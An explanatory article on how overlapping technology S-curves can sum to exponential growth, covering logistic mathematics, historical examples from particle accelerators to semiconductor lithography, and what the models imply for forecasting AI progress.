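# Overlapping S-curves as an explanation of exponential technological growth, and what they say about AI progress

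## What is a technology S-curve, and who first chained them together?

A technology S-curve is a graph of how well one technology performs as it matures. Performance rises slowly while engineers are still learning, then steeply, and then flattens as the technology nears some limit of physics or cost. Mathematicians call any curve of this shape a sigmoid. Measures that span several technologies can keep growing. Computing speed per dollar, for example, kept multiplying throughout the twentieth century, even as engineers abandoned relays and then vacuum tubes. One explanation is that each new technology takes over before the old one has stalled, so many overlapping S-curves add up to steady exponential growth. Physicists, historians of science and business strategists arrived at versions of this idea between the 1950s and 2001. It now bears on the debate among forecasters over whether progress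 in artificial intelligence will level off.

### The logistic curve

The standard formula for an S-curve is the logistic curve, which solves the differential equation

y' = k(1 − y/L)y

In this equation y is performance, y' is the speed at which performance is rising, k is the growth rate and L is the ceiling, the level at which the technology stops improving. The bracket works as a brake. While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is almost 1 and the equation reduces to y' = ky, whose solution is a pure exponential. As y approaches L the bracket shrinks to nothing and growth stops. Solving the equation gives

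y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the midpoint, the moment at which performance reaches half the ceiling. On a logistic curve the midpoint is also the inflection point, where the curve stops speeding up and starts slowing down. The three numbers k, L and t₀ fix the whole curve.

Suppose a technology starts at a performance of 1 and would double every year if nothing held it back (k = 0.693). The table compares pure doubling with two logistic curves that have the same starting point and the same k, but one has a ceiling ten times higher than the other.

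| Year | Pure exponential | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.99 | 7.94 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

After five years the three columns are within about 3% of each other, so a measurement error of 5% would hide the difference, even though the technology in the last column is then only five years from its midpoint. The columns stay close because the percentage growth rate at any moment is k(1 − y/L). A technology at 1% of its ceiling still grows at 99% of its original rate, and one at 10% of its ceiling grows at 90% of its original rate.

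*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) examines the problem in general. Early data determine an S-curve's growth rate but carry very little information about its ceiling, and the reverse is true of data from past the inflection point. Real technologies also need not follow the logistic formula. Sandberg and colleagues construct an S-curve that is exactly exponential until performance reaches half the ceiling, so even an infinite number of perfect measurements below that level would not reveal where the ceiling lies. Fitting a logistic curve to such data will still produce an estimate of the ceiling, but the estimate will be worthless.

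The practical record is poor too. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, but production kept rising. Even so, *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies that extrapolate technology trends and found that growth curves were still among the popular techniques.

### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

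Charts of technological progress usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth multiplies performance by the same factor every year, so it appears on this axis as a straight line. Taking the logarithm of y = Ce^(kt) gives ln y = ln C + kt, a line with slope k. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a line that bends upwards means the doubling time is shrinking.

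On the same axis, the logistic curve loses its slow start, because its percentage growth is fastest at the beginning. It looks like a straight line that gradually bends towards the horizontal. Saying that a curve is still an S on a logarithmic chart is a stronger claim than saying it is logistic, because it means the percentage growth rate first rose and then fell. Authors who write about chained S-curves often don't specify which of the two shapes they mean.

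### Performance, effort and adoption

Three different graphs are called S-curves. One plots performance against calendar time, as in the table above. Another, which managers associate with the consultant Richard Foster, plots performance against research effort. Asthana (1995), in *Jumping the technology s-curve*, describes Foster's version and explains that time can stand in for effort only where research spending stays level. He lists processors, jet engines, fertilizers and incandescent lamps among the technologies that people have plotted this way.

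The condition about level spending matters a lot. A technology might gain 10 points each time the total research ever done on it doubles. With a fixed annual budget, that total doubles after one more year, then after another two, four and eight, so progress slows and the technology seems to be nearing its limit. If the field grows so fast that total research doubles every year, the same technology gains a steady 10 points a year, even though the returns to effort are identical. A steady trend over time can therefore hide the fact that a technology is getting harder to improve, and progress will slow when funding stops growing.

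The remaining graph shows the share of potential users who have adopted a product. Its ceiling is known in advance, since adoption can't exceed 100%, and its shape comes from people imitating one another, with enthusiasts adopting first and laggards last. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, uses this kind of curve to forecast the move from fossil fuels to renewable energy. Adoption need not track performance, since a product can spread for decades after engineers have stopped improving it. The explanation of exponential growth by chained curves concerns performance, so from here on "S-curve" means a curve of performance against either time or effort.

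### From particle accelerators to Kurzweil

An early and unusually clean example of the chain comes from particle physics. Ekers writes in *Big and Small* that in 1954 Enrico Fermi presented the exponential growth in the energy of particle accelerators, the machines physicists use to probe the atomic nucleus. Physicists now call the chart of this growth the Livingston curve, after M. Stanley Livingston, who helped build the first cyclotron.

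Holton (1962), in *Scientific Research and Scholarship*, went through the chart machine by machine. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton built the first proton accelerator in the early 1930s, which reached about one million electron volts. The cyclotron of 1932 worked on a different principle and immediately reached higher energies. Its curve later flattened because particles gain mass as they approach the speed of light, and a machine that pushes them at a fixed frequency can then no longer add energy effectively. By that time other laboratories had electrostatic generators, and from 1940 betatrons. On a logarithmic axis, the highest energy available each year from any machine followed a roughly straight line, rising about tenfold every five years, for example from 500 million electron volts in 1948 to 5,000 million in 1953. Ekers gives a factor of 10¹⁰ over sixty years from 1930, or tenfold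 every six years, which is a little slower than Holton's figure.

Holton also warned that such charts plot quantities that are easy to count, such as energy, money and pages of articles, but don't measure how much better physicists understand nature.

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, came to chained curves from nearly the opposite direction. His *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) dealt with the size of science, measured by the number of scientists, journals and articles. The New York Review of Books, reviewing it that June, reported his finding that science had doubled every ten to fifteen years for almost three centuries. Another century at that rate would give the United States two scientists for every person, so the exponential had to be the lower half of an S-curve, and Price suspected that the bend had already begun. Sometimes, he thought, conditions change and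 a new curve begins with the old ceiling as its floor, as when universities were founded at the end of the Middle Ages. He called this "escalation". But a curve near its limit might also swing wildly or go flat, and Price offered no law by which a new curve had to appear. The later edition, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, also emphasizes that the growth is logistic and that saturation must follow.

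Professional forecasters were more confident. Their discipline had grown out of American military planning, and the National Academies date its modern beginning to *Toward New Horizons*, a 1945 report for the US Army Air Forces. In the 1960s forecasters took up the "envelope curve", which *Forecasting, Technological*, an encyclopedia article, defines as the overall curve that successive generations of a technology create as each improves on the last. The envelope follows whichever technology is the best available at the time. It appeals to forecasters because they can extend the trend without knowing what the next technology will be.

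The physicist and economist Robert Ayres was one of the method's defenders. Looking back in *Turning Point* (Ayres, 2006), he argued that the economy has a lot of inertia, so the future is more likely to continue past trends than to break with them. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but it includes no mechanism, so we can't use it to predict when it will fail.

Foster turned the S-curve into advice, which he pressed on managers in the 1980s, though Asthana dates the proposal itself to about 1970. Foster argued that a firm should track how much improvement each additional unit of research produces, and move its money to the successor technology before the existing one levels off. He thus treated the chain of S-curves as a matter of decisions that firms could get wrong, whereas the envelope forecasters had treated it as a feature of the trend.

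Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, gave the idea its broadest form. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) defines a "paradigm" as a method of solving a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip. Each paradigm follows an S-curve and runs out, and innovation then "turns the S curve of any specific paradigm into a continuing exponential." Kurzweil uses the phrase "Cascade of smaller 'S' Curves" in a heading about the essay's charts of communications technology. He repeats the phrase in *One Half an Argument*, published by Edge, in response to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who had asked whether he was choosing data points to fit the curves he wanted. Kurzweil said that adding more devices only made the pattern clearer, and cited five successive computing technologies in support.

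Kurzweil's 2001 essay differs from the earlier work in two ways. First, it claims that the growth rate was itself rising: computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years up to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. His envelope therefore bends upwards even on a logarithmic chart, where Holton's was straight. Second, it supplies a mathematical model in which the power of computers, V, is proportional to the knowledge of how to build them, W, while knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the power of the computers in use. So V = C₁W and W' = C₂V, which gives W' = C₁C₂W, and knowledge grows exponentially. When spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth is faster than exponential.

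Those equations include neither a ceiling nor a successor technology. The essay explains the same trend in two separate ways, by new technologies replacing old ones and by better tools speeding up invention. A straight line on a chart supports both explanations equally well. Kurzweil also places the number of Internet hosts beside the speed of computers, but the number of hosts measures adoption and would level off once everyone was connected, even if the equipment kept getting faster.

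### The terms for AI

Drawing such a chart for AI requires a list of successive technologies and a measure for the vertical axis. The candidate technologies are largely training methods. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text. A reasoning model is a language model trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, so that it works through a problem at length before answering.

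The vertical axis is harder to choose because AI has no natural unit like the electron volt. Most tests report the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly, so scores on any one test must flatten as they near 100%, even if models keep improving just as fast. Researchers have built two measures that avoid this problem. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks that a model completes 50% of the time (or 80%, under a stricter standard). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, combines many tests into a single score per model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

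A time horizon is a length of time, so it can meaningfully be said to double, and a straight line on a logarithmic axis means exponential growth, as it did for accelerators. The ECI, by contrast, has an arbitrary zero, like temperature in Celsius, so twice the score does not mean twice the capability. A straight line on an ECI chart shows only that the score rises by a steady number of points per year.

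## When do overlapping S-curves add up to exponential growth?

A chain of S-curves produces exponential growth only if it multiplies capability by the same factor over equal periods of time. This depends partly on how the curves combine. A new technology may multiply what the older ones deliver, as a better algorithm multiplies the useful output of any computer that runs it, or it may replace them, as the cyclotron replaced earlier accelerators. Both arrangements can produce exponential growth, but under different conditions. A closely related formula from the recent literature on AI gives growth that slows throughout.

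### Multiplying by the same factor at equal intervals

Suppose a new technology arrives every T years, and each one eventually multiplies capability by the same factor. If C(t) is capability at time t, then

ln C(t) = Σ h·s((t − iT)/w)

where the sum runs over the technologies, numbered by i, and s(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. Technology i reaches its midpoint at time iT, which makes T the spacing. Each curve adds h to the logarithm and so multiplies capability by e^h. A tenfold gain corresponds to h = ln 10, or about 2.30. The width w is 1/k, the inverse of the growth rate in the logistic formula, so a small w means an abrupt curve. Since s(u) passes 10% at u = −ln 9 and 90% at u = ln 9, the rise time is 2w·ln 9, or about 4.39w. These curves are S-shaped on the logarithmic axis.

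The growth rate of capability is the slope of ln C. Each technology adds a bump to that slope, highest at the technology's midpoint, and the area under the bump is h. One bump arrives every T years, so the growth rate averages h/T however wide or narrow the bumps are. The width affects only how far the growth rate swings around this average. Because the pattern repeats every T years, Fourier analysis separates it into a constant and a series of waves:

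growth rate = (h/T) · [1 + (2x/sinh x)·cos(2πt/T) + ...], with x = 2π²w/T

The term sinh x is (e^x − e^(−x))/2, which soon grows almost as fast as e^x, so the ripple shrinks very quickly as the curves widen relative to their spacing. The ripple's size relative to the average does not depend on h.

| Rise time divided by spacing | x | Leading ripple, relative to mean | Range of growth rate, relative to mean |
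|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.12 | 163% | 0.01 to 4.39 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 96% | 0.21 to 2.20 |
| 1 | 4.49 | 20% | 0.80 to 1.21 |
| 1.5 | 6.74 | 3.2% | 0.97 to 1.03 |
| 2 | 8.98 | 0.45% | 0.995 to 1.005 |

(In the top two rows the smaller waves matter as well, so the range is lopsided.)

The middle row is easy to check by hand. The slope of a logistic curve is s(1 − s)/w. When rise time equals spacing, the older curve reaches 90% as the newer one reaches 10%, halfway between their midpoints. Each then has a slope of 0.09/w, so together they give a growth rate of 0.18h/w. With T = 4.39w, that is 0.79 times the mean, and more distant curves raise it to 0.80. At a curve's midpoint, that curve alone contributes h/(4w), or 1.10 times the mean, and its neighbours raise this to 1.21.

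If the rise time is only half the spacing, the older curve has reached 98.8% of its ceiling at the halfway point and the newer one has barely started, so growth almost stops between technologies. If the rise time is twice the spacing, several curves are always climbing together, and as one slows, the next speeds up by almost exactly enough to make up for it.

Capability fluctuates much less around its trend than the growth rate does. With tenfold gains and a rise time equal to the spacing, capability stays within about 8% of an exact exponential. With a rise time of half the spacing, it stays within about 43%, even though growth is ten times faster at its peak than at its trough. Scatter in the measurements could easily hide a 43% deviation on a logarithmic chart that covers many factors of ten. A straight line on such a chart is therefore poor evidence that the underlying technologies overlapped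 smoothly.

### A late curve and a missing one

The formula can also be used to predict what happens when one technology does not arrive on time. Suppose each curve multiplies capability by 10 and has a rise time of two years, with midpoints two years apart at years 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Earlier curves have already brought capability to 1 at year 0, and it doubles about every seven months. The table changes only the arrival of the curve due at year 5.

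| Year | All on schedule | One curve a year late | One late, and all later curves wait | One curve missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 100 | 82 | 81 | 79 |
| 5 | 316 | 126 | 123 | 100 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 398 | 324 | 126 |
| 7 | 3,160 | 2,580 | 1,000 | 325 |
| 8 | 10,000 | 9,750 | 3,160 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 31,600 | 10,000 |

If only one curve is late, growth slows temporarily. Capability grows by a factor of 1.5 between years 4 and 5 instead of 3.2, and an observer in year 5 might reasonably conclude that progress was ending. Two curves then rise almost together, and capability grows 25-fold between years 6 and 8. By year 10, capability is where it would have been without the delay.

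However, if each technology depends on the one before it, a one-year delay also delays all the later curves. The field then stays a year behind permanently, with about a third of the capability it would have had. If a curve never arrives, capability is lower by a factor of ten, which is equivalent to two years of growth. In both cases growth returns to its old rate, so the chart shows two parallel straight lines with a flatter stretch between them. The slope changes only if the average gain per curve or the average spacing between curves changes.

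### Adding curves with rising ceilings

The accelerators of the previous section did not multiply one another's energies. Each new type of machine simply had a higher ceiling. For technologies like these it is more natural to add the curves:

C(t) = Σ L·r^i·s((t − iT)/w)

Here L·r^i is the ceiling of technology i, so each ceiling is r times the last. Now wait T years. Every curve stands where its predecessor stood, except that it is r times taller, so the whole sum is r times what it was:

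C(t + T) = r·C(t)

Capability grows at an average rate of ln r/T, and measurements taken exactly T years apart would lie on a perfect exponential. The same argument works if C is the best single technology at each date, which is how the forecasters define an envelope. Between measurements, capability again ripples around the exponential. With tenfold steps and a rise time equal to the spacing, the sum stays within about 4.5% of an exact exponential.

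The construction works only if (ln r)/T, the growth rate of the envelope, is less than 1/w, the growth rate of a logistic curve long before its midpoint. Each technology therefore has to start out growing faster than the envelope. If a future technology grew more slowly, it would also shrink more slowly going back in time, so at some earlier date it would have been above the best technology of that date. With infinitely many future technologies, the sum would be infinite today.

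If the ceilings rise tenfold every two years, the envelope grows at a rate of 1.15 a year, so w must be below 0.87 years and the rise time below 3.8 years, or 1.9 times the spacing. If they rise a hundredfold every two years, the rise time must be shorter than the spacing. So when the jumps between ceilings are very large, the individual curves can't be very long and gentle. The multiplying construction doesn't have this limit.

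Regularly spaced S-curves don't add up to exponential growth unless their ceilings rise in proportion to the total already reached. If each curve adds the same amount at equal intervals, the total rises in steps that average out to linear growth, and its percentage growth falls towards zero. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) models AI as a sum of S-curves, each with its own ceiling, midpoint and width. It fits the model to cumulative counts of notable AI systems and research papers, which measure activity more than performance. The formula leaves the ceilings free, so it would fit linear growth as readily as exponential growth. It also contains a finite number of curves, so any fit must level off after the last one.

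Adding and multiplying S-curves differ most when one technology is missing. In the multiplying chain, the loss was tenfold and permanent. Removing one curve from the adding version of the tenfold, two-year chain lowers capability by two-thirds at that curve's midpoint, but by only about 1% four years later, because the next curves have much higher ceilings.

### A product of sigmoids that slows down

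Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that AI progress may consist of separate technologies whose effects multiply. They treat the base language model as one technology and reasoning as another. To show how such a model behaves in general, they prove a theorem about a product of k logistic curves:

f(x) = s(x − α)·s(x − 2α)·...·s(x − kα)

Here x is time, and the curves have midpoints at α, 2α and so on up to kα, with α at least 2. Like the first construction, this one multiplies evenly spaced curves, but it behaves differently. The slope of ln s(u) is 1 − s(u), which is close to 1 before a curve's midpoint and close to 0 after it. The growth rate of f is the sum of these slopes, so it roughly equals the number of curves that haven't yet reached their midpoints. With four curves whose midpoints are at 4, 8, 12 and 16, the growth rate is 3.88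 at x = 2, 3.00 at x = 6, 2.00 at x = 10, 1.00 at x = 14 and 0.12 at x = 18.

The theorem, numbered 3.1, turns this into bounds. Before x = 0, f(x) lies within a factor of five of an exponential that grows at rate k. Between the midpoints, the proof splits the product in two. The curves already past their midpoints multiply to something between 1/4 and 1, so they hardly matter. The curves still ahead are each close to an exponential, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The exponents form the series α + 2α + 3α and so on, whose sum grows with the square of the number of terms. The result is roughly

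f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)·(k − x/α)²)

After the last midpoint, f lies between 1/4 and 1. Ge and colleagues write that in the middle stage "progress continues exponentially until the final inflection point", though they add that the base of the exponent decays. The logarithm of f is a downward-opening parabola with slope k − x/α, so the growth rate falls steadily throughout and ends at zero. No part of the middle stage is straight on a logarithmic chart.

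A plain logistic curve starts near zero and grows exponentially from the indefinite past, so it is already growing before its technology exists. In a product of these curves, a technology that nobody will invent for decades contributes as much growth today as the newest working one. Growth is therefore fastest at the start, when all k technologies contribute, and slows as they level off one by one.

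The regression that Ge and colleagues fit to AI models has a different form:

capability = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Here "base" and "reasoning" are each logistic curves over time. The "1 +" means that reasoning leaves capability unchanged until it arrives, and then multiplies it by up to 1 + γ₂. The theorem drops this term for simplicity, and its conclusion depends on the omission. If R = 1 + γ₂ and u is time measured from the midpoint in units of w, the factor's growth rate is exactly

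(1/w) · [s(u + ln R) − s(u)]

The first term switches growth on at about u = −ln R, and the second switches it off at about u = 0. A plain logistic factor only switches growth off. Each factor with a "1 +" therefore adds one bump of area ln R to the growth rate, as in the first construction. When these factors are evenly spaced, the growth rate averages ln R/T with no downward drift. If T equals w·ln R, each technology switches on exactly as its predecessor switches off, and the growth rate is constant.

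Ge and colleagues are right that growth ends when the supply of new technologies ends, which is true of every construction here. But the steady slowdown before then comes from the simplified product. They acknowledge that multiplication is itself an assumption that needs more validation. How well their regression fits the record of AI models is a separate question.

### Shorter gaps and the knife edge

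So far the spacing has been constant. If it shrinks, growth becomes faster than exponential. Coren (2001), in *Empirical Evidence for a Law of Information Growth*, built this into an equation for what Price had called escalation, the start of a new curve from the ceiling of the old one:

dx/dt = r₀·x·|1 − x/X₁|·|1 − x/X₂|·...

The X's are successive ceilings, and each new factor appears only when its cycle begins. Once x is far above X₁, the factor |1 − x/X₁| is close to x/X₁, which is much greater than 1. Finished cycles therefore speed up later ones, so the gaps between cycles get shorter and an infinite series of cycles fits into a finite time. Heylighen calls this model "logistic escalation" in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*.

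Coren applied it to thirteen events from the Big Bang to the digital computer and found that each was about 4.6 times closer to a common end date than the one before. Printing and the computer fit this pattern only after he moved the end date from 2000 to about 2135.

This is weak support for the equation. Coren writes that "the quantitative theory itself directed event selection", so the straight line partly reflects his choice of events. In his appendix, Coren also finds that the ratio between successive gaps shrinks with every cycle, but he then adds up the gaps as if the ratio were constant, and that assumption produces the straight line. Growth in the equation also falls to zero at x = X₁, so x approaches the first ceiling but never crosses it unless something outside the equation pushes it over.

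Theodore Modis also studied milestones in the history of the universe and drew the opposite conclusion from a similar pattern. According to *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, his milestones could be either a sequence that ends in a singularity or the first half of a larger logistic curve, and he preferred the logistic curve.

The effect of changing gaps is easier to see in the multiplying chain. Suppose each gap is q times the previous one, and the rise times change in proportion. The table shows how many years pass before the 5th, 10th and 20th tenfold gain if the first gap is two years.

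| Each gap compared with the last | 5th gain | 10th gain | 20th gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter (q = 0.9) | 8.2 | 13.0 | 17.6 |
| Equal (q = 1) | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 10% longer (q = 1.1) | 12.2 | 31.9 | 115 |

In the top row, infinitely many gains would arrive within 20 years. In the bottom row, growth never stops, but it becomes slower than any exponential. Only equal gaps give exponential growth. After five gains, the top and bottom rows are still within about two years of the middle row, so uncertain dates could hide the difference.

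We can connect this to the equation economists often use for growth. After n gains, ln C = nh and the growth rate is about h/(T·q^n). Substituting for n and smoothing out the steps gives

C' = (h/T)·C^p, with p = 1 + ln(1/q)/h

The exponent p is exactly 1 when the gaps are equal. It rises to 1.046 if each gap is 10% shorter than the last, and falls to 0.959 if each is 10% longer. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) discusses the same equation for AI systems that help to build their successors. Capability reaches infinity at a finite date if the exponent is above 1, and grows more slowly than exponentially if it is below 1. Economists call the exponential case a "knife-edge solution" because an exponent chosen at random would almost never be exactly 1.

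Ord thinks this argument relies too much on the choice of equation. Real improvement comes in rounds, and each round takes time. He proves that capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if it rises without bound and infinitely many rounds take a finite total time. The total time is finite if the rounds shrink in proportion to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but not if they shrink in proportion to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If the rounds in the tenfold chain follow the slower sequence, the nth gain arrives after roughly T·ln n years, so the number of gains grows exponentially with time. Capability then grows as the exponential of an exponential, but it stays finite at every date.

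He also thinks the time per round is very unlikely to shrink to zero. Suppose it falls for a while and then reaches a minimum, perhaps because factories and experiments can't go any faster. If each round still adds the same percentage, growth settles into an ordinary exponential at the higher rate. This makes the knife edge less implausible than it first appears, because a minimum would hold the time per round steady without any coincidence. But it wouldn't hold the gain per round steady, and that may shrink as the easier improvements run out.

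### What sets the gains and the spacing?

Heylighen doubts that innovations arrive at regular intervals, because each would have to wait until its predecessor had saturated. That is plausible for a few ideas that dominate a whole society, but much less so for the many smaller inventions that compete with and depend on one another. Time to saturation also varies. Mobile phones and the World Wide Web appeared at about the same time, but phones spread much faster in most countries because they were cheaper and easier to learn. His examples concern adoption, but similar reasons apply to performance, since some technologies take far more engineering than others.

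Irregular arrivals alone do not prevent exponential growth. Suppose the gaps in the tenfold chain vary randomly and independently between one and three years. The 25th gain still arrives around year 50, typically within three years either way. Capability at year 50 may therefore differ from the expected 10²⁵-fold growth by a factor of about 30, which is small enough that a logarithmic chart would still look nearly straight. Random variation in the size of the gains averages out in the same way. Growth stays exponential only if the average gain and the average gap do not drift, and the table above shows how much even a 10% drift per technology can change the result.

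One attempt to derive the steps instead of assuming them makes each ceiling depend on earlier progress. Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette (2009), in *Punctuated Evolution due to Delayed Carrying Capacity*, change the logistic equation so that the ceiling is a + b·x(t − τ). The constant a is the ceiling that nature provides, x(t − τ) is the level that the system had reached a time τ earlier, and b measures how much that past level raises the present ceiling. The equation becomes

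dx/dt = x − x²/(a + b·x(t − τ))

with time measured in units of the initial growth time. If τ is long, x climbs to its ceiling and waits there. After a delay of τ the ceiling rises in response to that climb, and x climbs again. A single equation thus generates a whole staircase of S-curves, with steps whose length depends on τ.

Whether growth is exponential depends on b. When b is above 1, each plateau is about b times the last, and Yukalov and colleagues find that growth is exponential on average. When b is between 0 and 1, the steps get smaller and x levels off at a/(1 − b), which is 10 if a = 1 and b = 0.9. When b is exactly 1, each plateau exceeds the last by a, so growth continues forever but is only linear.

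Any value of b above 1 gives exponential growth, provided the ceiling rises in direct proportion to past achievement. If a tenfold rise in x raised the next ceiling only fivefold, the steps would shrink and growth would eventually stop. The equation also assumes that b and τ stay the same from one curve to the next, though nothing in the mathematics requires this. In a real technology, they depend on how quickly engineers, firms and funders find a successor and how much better it is.

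## Why does the next technology arrive before the old one stalls?

The overlapping-curves explanation assumes that new technologies will keep arriving in time to replace old ones. Engineers and economists have proposed four reasons why they might. Effort shifts to whatever is limiting performance, possible successors already exist in laboratories, whole industries work towards common targets, and overall progress averages over many small improvements. Much of the detailed evidence comes from computer chips, particularly from lithography, the process that prints circuit patterns onto silicon. This evidence gives each explanation some support, but also shows that old technologies can last much longer than experts expect, so a successor doesn't always have to arrive on time.

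### Effort moves to the bottleneck

When one part of a system stops improving, firms gain more by working on an alternative, so they switch. Computer scientists call this technology jumping. In 1974 Robert Dennard's team at IBM showed how engineers could shrink transistors without using more power per unit of area, so each generation of chips could run faster without overheating. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, rose from about 5 million in 1981 to 2 billion in 2000. By then transistors were so small that current leaked through them, and from about 2002 heat held clock speeds at around 3.5 billion steps per second. Chipmakers responded by putting two processors on each chip, and later many more, so total computation kept rising.

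Adding processors moved the bottleneck from hardware to software. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction p of a program has to run in sequence, n processors speed it up by a factor of 1/(p + (1 − p)/n). With p = 10%, sixteen processors make the program 6.4 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than ten times faster. Programmers got around the limit by concentrating on work that splits into many independent pieces, such as searching a large database, where more processors can handle more data in the same time. Progress also depends on users, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled roughly every four years and only a growing market can pay for that.

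Technology jumping explains where engineers look for the next technology, but not why they find one. Many drivers would like a car that travels 1,600 miles on a gallon of fuel, but nobody knows how to build it. The chip example also depends on the choice of measure. The exponential trend continued only in total operations per second. Clock speed flattened, and programs that can't be split across processors gained little from the extra ones.

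### Successors waiting in the laboratory

A firm can only switch to a technology that already partly works. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned template (a mask) onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating (a resist). Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines, so electron beams and X-rays were obvious successors to visible and ultraviolet light. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) reports that firms were investing in electron beams and X-rays before 1970. At least one company used electron beams in production by 1977, and IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-rays.

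Neither technology took over. Engineers designed the first X-ray machines to print lines 1 to 1.5 micrometres wide (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre). By 1994 optical machines had improved so much that X-ray machines had to print lines about 0.1 micrometres wide to compete. X-ray masks were fragile and had to be the same size as the finished pattern, whereas optical masks could be five times larger. According to the trade site SemiWiki, the method also needed a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, as its source of X-rays.

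Backers of electron-beam lithography expected it to replace optical lithography, but it was too slow for mass production. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography*, mask makers adopted electron beams to supply a new generation of optical machines. This helped to prolong the use of optical lithography.

A stock of candidate technologies makes replacement possible, but it doesn't determine when replacement happens or which candidate succeeds. In hindsight, it is also easy to find the laboratory prototype that became the next technology and overlook the many that failed.

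### Shared targets

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, from about 64 to about 65,000 by 1975. He was right, and in 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. The industry then adopted Moore's law as a target, which gave the firms that supply chipmaking a common date to aim for. A new generation of chips needs lenses, masks, resists and machines from different firms, and no firm gains much by being ready before the others.

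Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, describe how the chip industry revised its roadmap when a technology was late. In 1991, the industry expected machines using ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres to arrive in 1996. It assumed that the older 248-nanometre machines could print lines no finer than 250 nanometres. But the new machines lacked a suitable resist, so the industry lowered the expected limit of the old machines to 150 nanometres in its 1997 roadmap and to 130 in its 1999 roadmap, and firms shifted research money to match. The old machines reached 130 nanometres in 2001.

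A roadmap can keep a trend going by redirecting effort when a successor falls behind schedule. But people also adjust targets to what engineers can achieve, as Moore did in 1975, and targets can't explain why computing speed grew exponentially for decades before Moore proposed his law in 1965. Expectations can also slow a technology down. Henderson cites Clayton Christensen's research on disk drives, in which firms that believed a component was near its limit moved their money to rival technologies, and so helped make the belief come true.

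### Many small curves

*Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) argues that a single product follows an S-curve, while a broad capability such as computation, storage or bandwidth tends to grow exponentially because it spans many technologies. This is plausible, but whether the total grows smoothly depends on how the individual S-curves overlap.

When the multiplying chain from the previous section has a rise time of half the spacing, its growth rate varies between 0.21 and 2.20 times the average. If four such chains each contribute a quarter of the total gain and their midpoints are evenly staggered, together they are equivalent to one chain with a quarter of the spacing. The rise time is then twice the spacing, and the growth rate stays within 0.5% of its average.

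In practice, nobody arranges the timing this neatly. If the four chains are out of step at random, the main wave in the growth rate typically shrinks only from 96% of the average to 48%, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of chains. Bringing the wave below 10% would take about a hundred chains. If all the chains stall for the same reason, as when heat stopped clock speeds rising across the industry, the waves don't cancel. Even when averaging makes growth smoother, it can't keep growth going once the individual technologies run out.

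### A ceiling that kept moving

All four explanations assume that the old technology reaches its limits at a time set by the technology itself. Henderson's history of optical lithography shows that experts can badly misjudge when this will happen, even when they know the physics.

The finest line that a lithography machine can print is

line width = k₁ × wavelength / NA

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures the size of the lens and k₁ depends on the optics and the resist. Around 1980 experts believed that k₁ was about 1 and that wavelengths below about 240 nanometres were impractical. They also thought that larger lenses would not help, because these reduce the depth of focus, the distance over which the image stays sharp:

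depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / NA²

Chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the line width. Measured in wavelengths, depth of focus is 0.5/NA² and line width is 1/NA, where NA is the lens's numerical aperture, so the requirement limits NA to 0.167. At a wavelength of 240 nanometres, the finest possible line is then 1.44 micrometres. Experts expected X-rays or electron beams to replace optical lithography before the end of the 1980s.

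Then almost every assumption changed except the wavelength. Nikon and Canon designed much better lenses. Chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus equal to the line width, which allows an NA of 0.5. Better resists and tighter process control reduced k₁.

| | Assumed around 1980 | Henderson's figures in 1994 | Effect on finest line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of focus needed, relative to line width | 3 | 1 | Allows larger lenses |
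| NA | 0.167 | 0.5 | 3 times finer |
| k₁ | 1.0 | 0.5 (in research settings) | 2 times finer |
| Wavelength | 240 nm | 240 nm | None |
| Finest line | 1.44 µm | 0.24 µm | 6 times finer |

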